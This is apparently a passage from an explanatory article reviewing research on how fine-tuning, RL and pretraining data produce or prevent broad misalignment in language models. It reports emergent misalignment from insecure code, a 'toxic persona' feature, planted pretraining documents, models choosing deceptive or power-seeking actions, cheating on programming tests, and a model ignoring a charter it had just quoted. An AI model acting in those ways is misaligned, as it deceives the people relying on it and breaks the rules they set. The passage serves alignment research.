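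Training could cause misalignment even when only some of the examples were bad. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that were bad. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) were wrong, but for insecure code it took 75%. Two datasets of the same size, with the same share of bad examples, could therefore have quite different effects.

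To find out why the effect spread, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Of about 2.1 million features, ten controlled misalignment most strongly. The most important of these responded most to pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

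Their explanation is that the model learns many characters from pretraining text, some of them villains. When fine-tuning rewards bad car advice, playing a villain is an easy way to produce it, and a villain also gives bad answers about money and politics. The fine-tuning data covers only cars, but it strengthens a character learned in pretraining that can affect answers on nearly any topic. If this is right, the second step fails whenever a small dataset can select a broad pattern of behaviour that the model already learned in pretraining.

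Wang and colleagues again found broad misalignment when they used RL to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers in four fields, although each reward carries at most a few bits of information. They suggest that misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already has some representation of it.

In this case, the broad change in behaviour was also easy to reverse. Further training on secure code, for 35 steps of four examples each, reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

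Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's RL data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training on ordinary RL data alone, it did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

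In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the 5%. The model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests for deception and for cheating on programming tasks. When they instead left out health and science conversations, the model still improved on health evaluations. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from direct overlap between training and test topics.

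Small datasets do not always have broad effects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text linked to misaligned personas and found stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses that a model had written from the same content did.

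The training method matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a model with 32 billion parameters. Training a small set of added weights on insecure code activated a misaligned persona, but updating all the model's weights on the same data did not, even though the token ratio would be the same for both runs.

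### Documents about AI in pretraining

A small amount of pretraining data can also have a large effect. A fixed number of planted documents can change a model's behaviour however large the rest of the corpus is. Several teams have tried to use this to improve models' behaviour by adding text about how AI systems behave to the training data before post-training begins.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion of mid-training data. They trained one model on ordinary data and another on data with most of the text about AI removed. For the other two, they added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

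Tice and colleagues then gave each base model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the questions drawn from articles. As a safeguard, they wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
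|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents also improved results on the textbook questions, but the bad ones did not worsen them. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations from Olmo 3's Instruct data and 270,000 preference comparisons. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining data still chose the misaligned action on article questions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good documents.

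This looks like a case where the effects of pretraining outlasted post-training, and the token counts seem consistent with that. The SFT stage used about 4 billion tokens over two epochs, so the ratio of pretraining and mid-training tokens to SFT tokens was about 140:1, close to that of Olmo 3 7B Think. But the added documents made up only about 1% of the pretraining data. That small percentage is misleading because the documents were still more than a third larger than the whole SFT stage.

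The subjects the data covered explain the result at least as well as the amount of data does. The post-training data included about 150,000 safety conversations, but most concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous content. The tests were about deception and the pursuit of power, which were also the subjects of the synthetic documents. Post-training data on those subjects might have closed the gap, but Tice and colleagues did not test that.

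Timing mattered less than one might expect. Adding 500 million tokens of good documents in a short extra stage at the end of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when about 11 times as many tokens were spread through the whole of training. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary data, so post-trained models don't simply adopt the behaviour described in their pretraining text.

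The experiment was limited to small models, multiple-choice tests, and post-training without RL. Training on the good documents also did not protect models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

OpenAI tried the method on a stronger model and found a much smaller effect. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used about 340 million tokens of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on the good documents, another on the bad ones and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and question answering, without safety training.

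| Type of test | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | Good documents best, bad documents worst, with smaller gaps than in the original study |
| Realistic chats | Little consistent difference between good and bad documents; both as good as or better than neither |
| Tasks in which the model acts as an agent | No significant difference on average |

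The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. The second step of the argument implies this, but it implies it for pretraining-style text as much as for post-training data. OpenAI also found that RL influenced alignment more than the documents did, even though the RL tasks had no direct connection with alignment. The company notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### A few examples against millions of tokens

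Baines and colleagues tested whether a few contrary examples can override the effect of a large volume of mid-training text. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter of fairness rules or hire the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AI systems that follow the charter. They then gave it ordinary instruction training, followed by 8,192 examples of the task.

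In the first version, the right crew under the charter was always also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show which criterion the model should follow. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The second version changed 164 of the 8,192 examples so that the AI clearly put price first. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The paper gives the length of those 164 examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. The charter documents were about 2,400 to 4,200 times as large, but the smaller dataset still performed better.

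The model's knowledge hardly changed. In ordinary conversation it could still describe the charter, and it still stated a preference for rules over profit. In a related experiment, a different model trained with RL sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. A model's behaviour can clearly differ from what its knowledge would suggest, as the third step of the argument assumes. But here both came from the same mid-training text, so the difference can't be due to the amount of data behind each.

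The 164 examples had a big advantage because they showed the same task as the test. Most of the 190 million tokens described the charter in other forms, although some documents showed an AI applying it. The result supports the second step, because data close to the tested situation had far more effect than a huge volume of less similar data.

Baines and colleagues also tested coverage on its own. The charter had seven clauses, and in this experiment every fine-tuning example followed the charter but used only five of them. The model learned those five fully, with or without the charter documents. For the two clauses that appeared only in the documents, the results were uneven:

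| Model | Followed the missing clauses, without charter documents | With charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that demonstrated these two clauses with documents that only described them. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on some rules made the models worse at following the others. At least with these methods, describing a value in many documents is evidently a poor substitute for showing it in the relevant situation. Most of the experiments used a single training run, and the leading companies may have better techniques.

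These results are hard to reconcile with emergent misalignment, where training on cars changed answers about money. One possible reason is that the charter was new to the models. Models learn during pretraining how a villain behaves in almost any situation, but an invented rule about hiring crews isn't tied to any such familiar character. If so, training on a small dataset should spread honesty or malice more easily than the details of a company's policy. No experiment described here tests that comparison directly.

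### How much post-training data is about values?

The token ratio also doesn't show what the post-training data contains. The ratio of pretraining to SFT tokens has fallen sharply since 2022, but NVIDIA's figures for Nemotron 3 Ultra suggest that most of the growth in SFT data has been for purposes other than teaching values.

| Type of SFT data | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.7 million |
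| Competitive programming | 3.5 million |
| Code for designing computer chips | 1.2 million |
| Tasks in a computer terminal | 370,000 |
| Safety | 135,000 |
| Code for graphics processors | 100,000 |

Safety makes up about 1.5% of the examples in this table. The true share is lower, because the table leaves out categories for which NVIDIA gives no total, such as chat and science.

The number of distinct safety situations is smaller still. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, about 45,000 of the safety examples are in English, which NVIDIA reused from the previous model, Nemotron 3 Super. The other 90,000 are translations into six languages, about 15,000 in each. Translation may help the model behave consistently across languages, but it adds no new situations. Between the two models, NVIDIA more than quadrupled its terminal examples.

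Olmo 3's Instruct data has about 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million, or 7%. Ultra's SFT run used about 20 times as many tokens as Olmo 3 Instruct's, but its dataset had slightly fewer safety examples.

NVIDIA doesn't give the length of its safety examples. If they average 1,000 tokens, they total 135 million, or about 0.2% of Ultra's 70.3 billion SFT tokens. The ratio of pretraining tokens to safety tokens, counting prompts and one pass over the safety data, would then be about 148,000:1. Counted the same way, InstructGPT's ratio for all its demonstrations was about 52,000:1. So the ratio of pretraining data to data about values could be as high as ever, or higher, even though the overall ratio has fallen to 285:1.

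However, training examples that aren't about safety also shape a model's values. Chat data teaches it how to treat people, and a coding example can teach it whether to admit that a test failed. Emergent misalignment came from coding data with no explicit moral content. NVIDIA filtered its software-engineering examples to remove records in which the agent edited code without running the tests. This filtering may teach the model some honesty about finished work as well as good engineering.

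Values also enter at other stages. NVIDIA put multiple-choice questions about moral situations, with written reasoning, into Ultra's pretraining data and included safety tasks in the main RL run. It also trained a separate teacher model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents and other tool results, then distilled this behaviour into Ultra.

These later stages, which the 285:1 ratio leaves out, produced nearly all of the improvement in at least one behaviour related to honesty. NVIDIA trained another teacher to decline to answer when it was unsure instead of inventing something. On a benchmark that measures how well a model avoids false answers, Ultra scored 4.8 after SFT, 46.3 after RL and 78.7 after distillation.
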